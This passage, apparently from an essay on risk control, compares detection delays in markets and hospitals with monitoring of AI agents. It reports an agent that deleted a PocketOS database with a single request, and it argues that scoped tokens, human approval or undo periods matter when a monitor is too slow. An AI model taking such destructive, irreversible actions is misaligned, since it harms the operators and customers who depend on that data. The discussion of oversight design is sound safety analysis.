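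The limit-up limit-down rule pauses trading after just over 15 seconds at the edge of a price band, but by then the price may have moved the full width of the band. Sepsis alerts changed over weeks, so a hospital had time to collect several daily readings and check a sample of patients before deciding. The main difficulty was measuring the alerts' accuracy, rather than raising an alarm quickly enough.

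No detection rule would have been fast enough to stop the PocketOS deletion. The agent made a single request, so a monitor of deletions would have shown nothing unusual until the damage was done. A token limited to the staging environment or a requirement for human approval could have prevented the deletion. Railway's later change gives people 48 hours to notice a missing database, which is easily enough time even with an hourly monitor.

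An operator can make this comparison before granting a license. If the share of bad restarts rises to 10%, the agent makes about 11 bad restarts during the detection delay calculated earlier. That may be acceptable if each loses only 500 requests, but not if each can destroy a customer's data. If the agent could do more harm within that delay than the operator can accept, monitoring alone does not justify the license. The operator also needs a hard limit on the action, approval before each action, or a period in which people can undo it.
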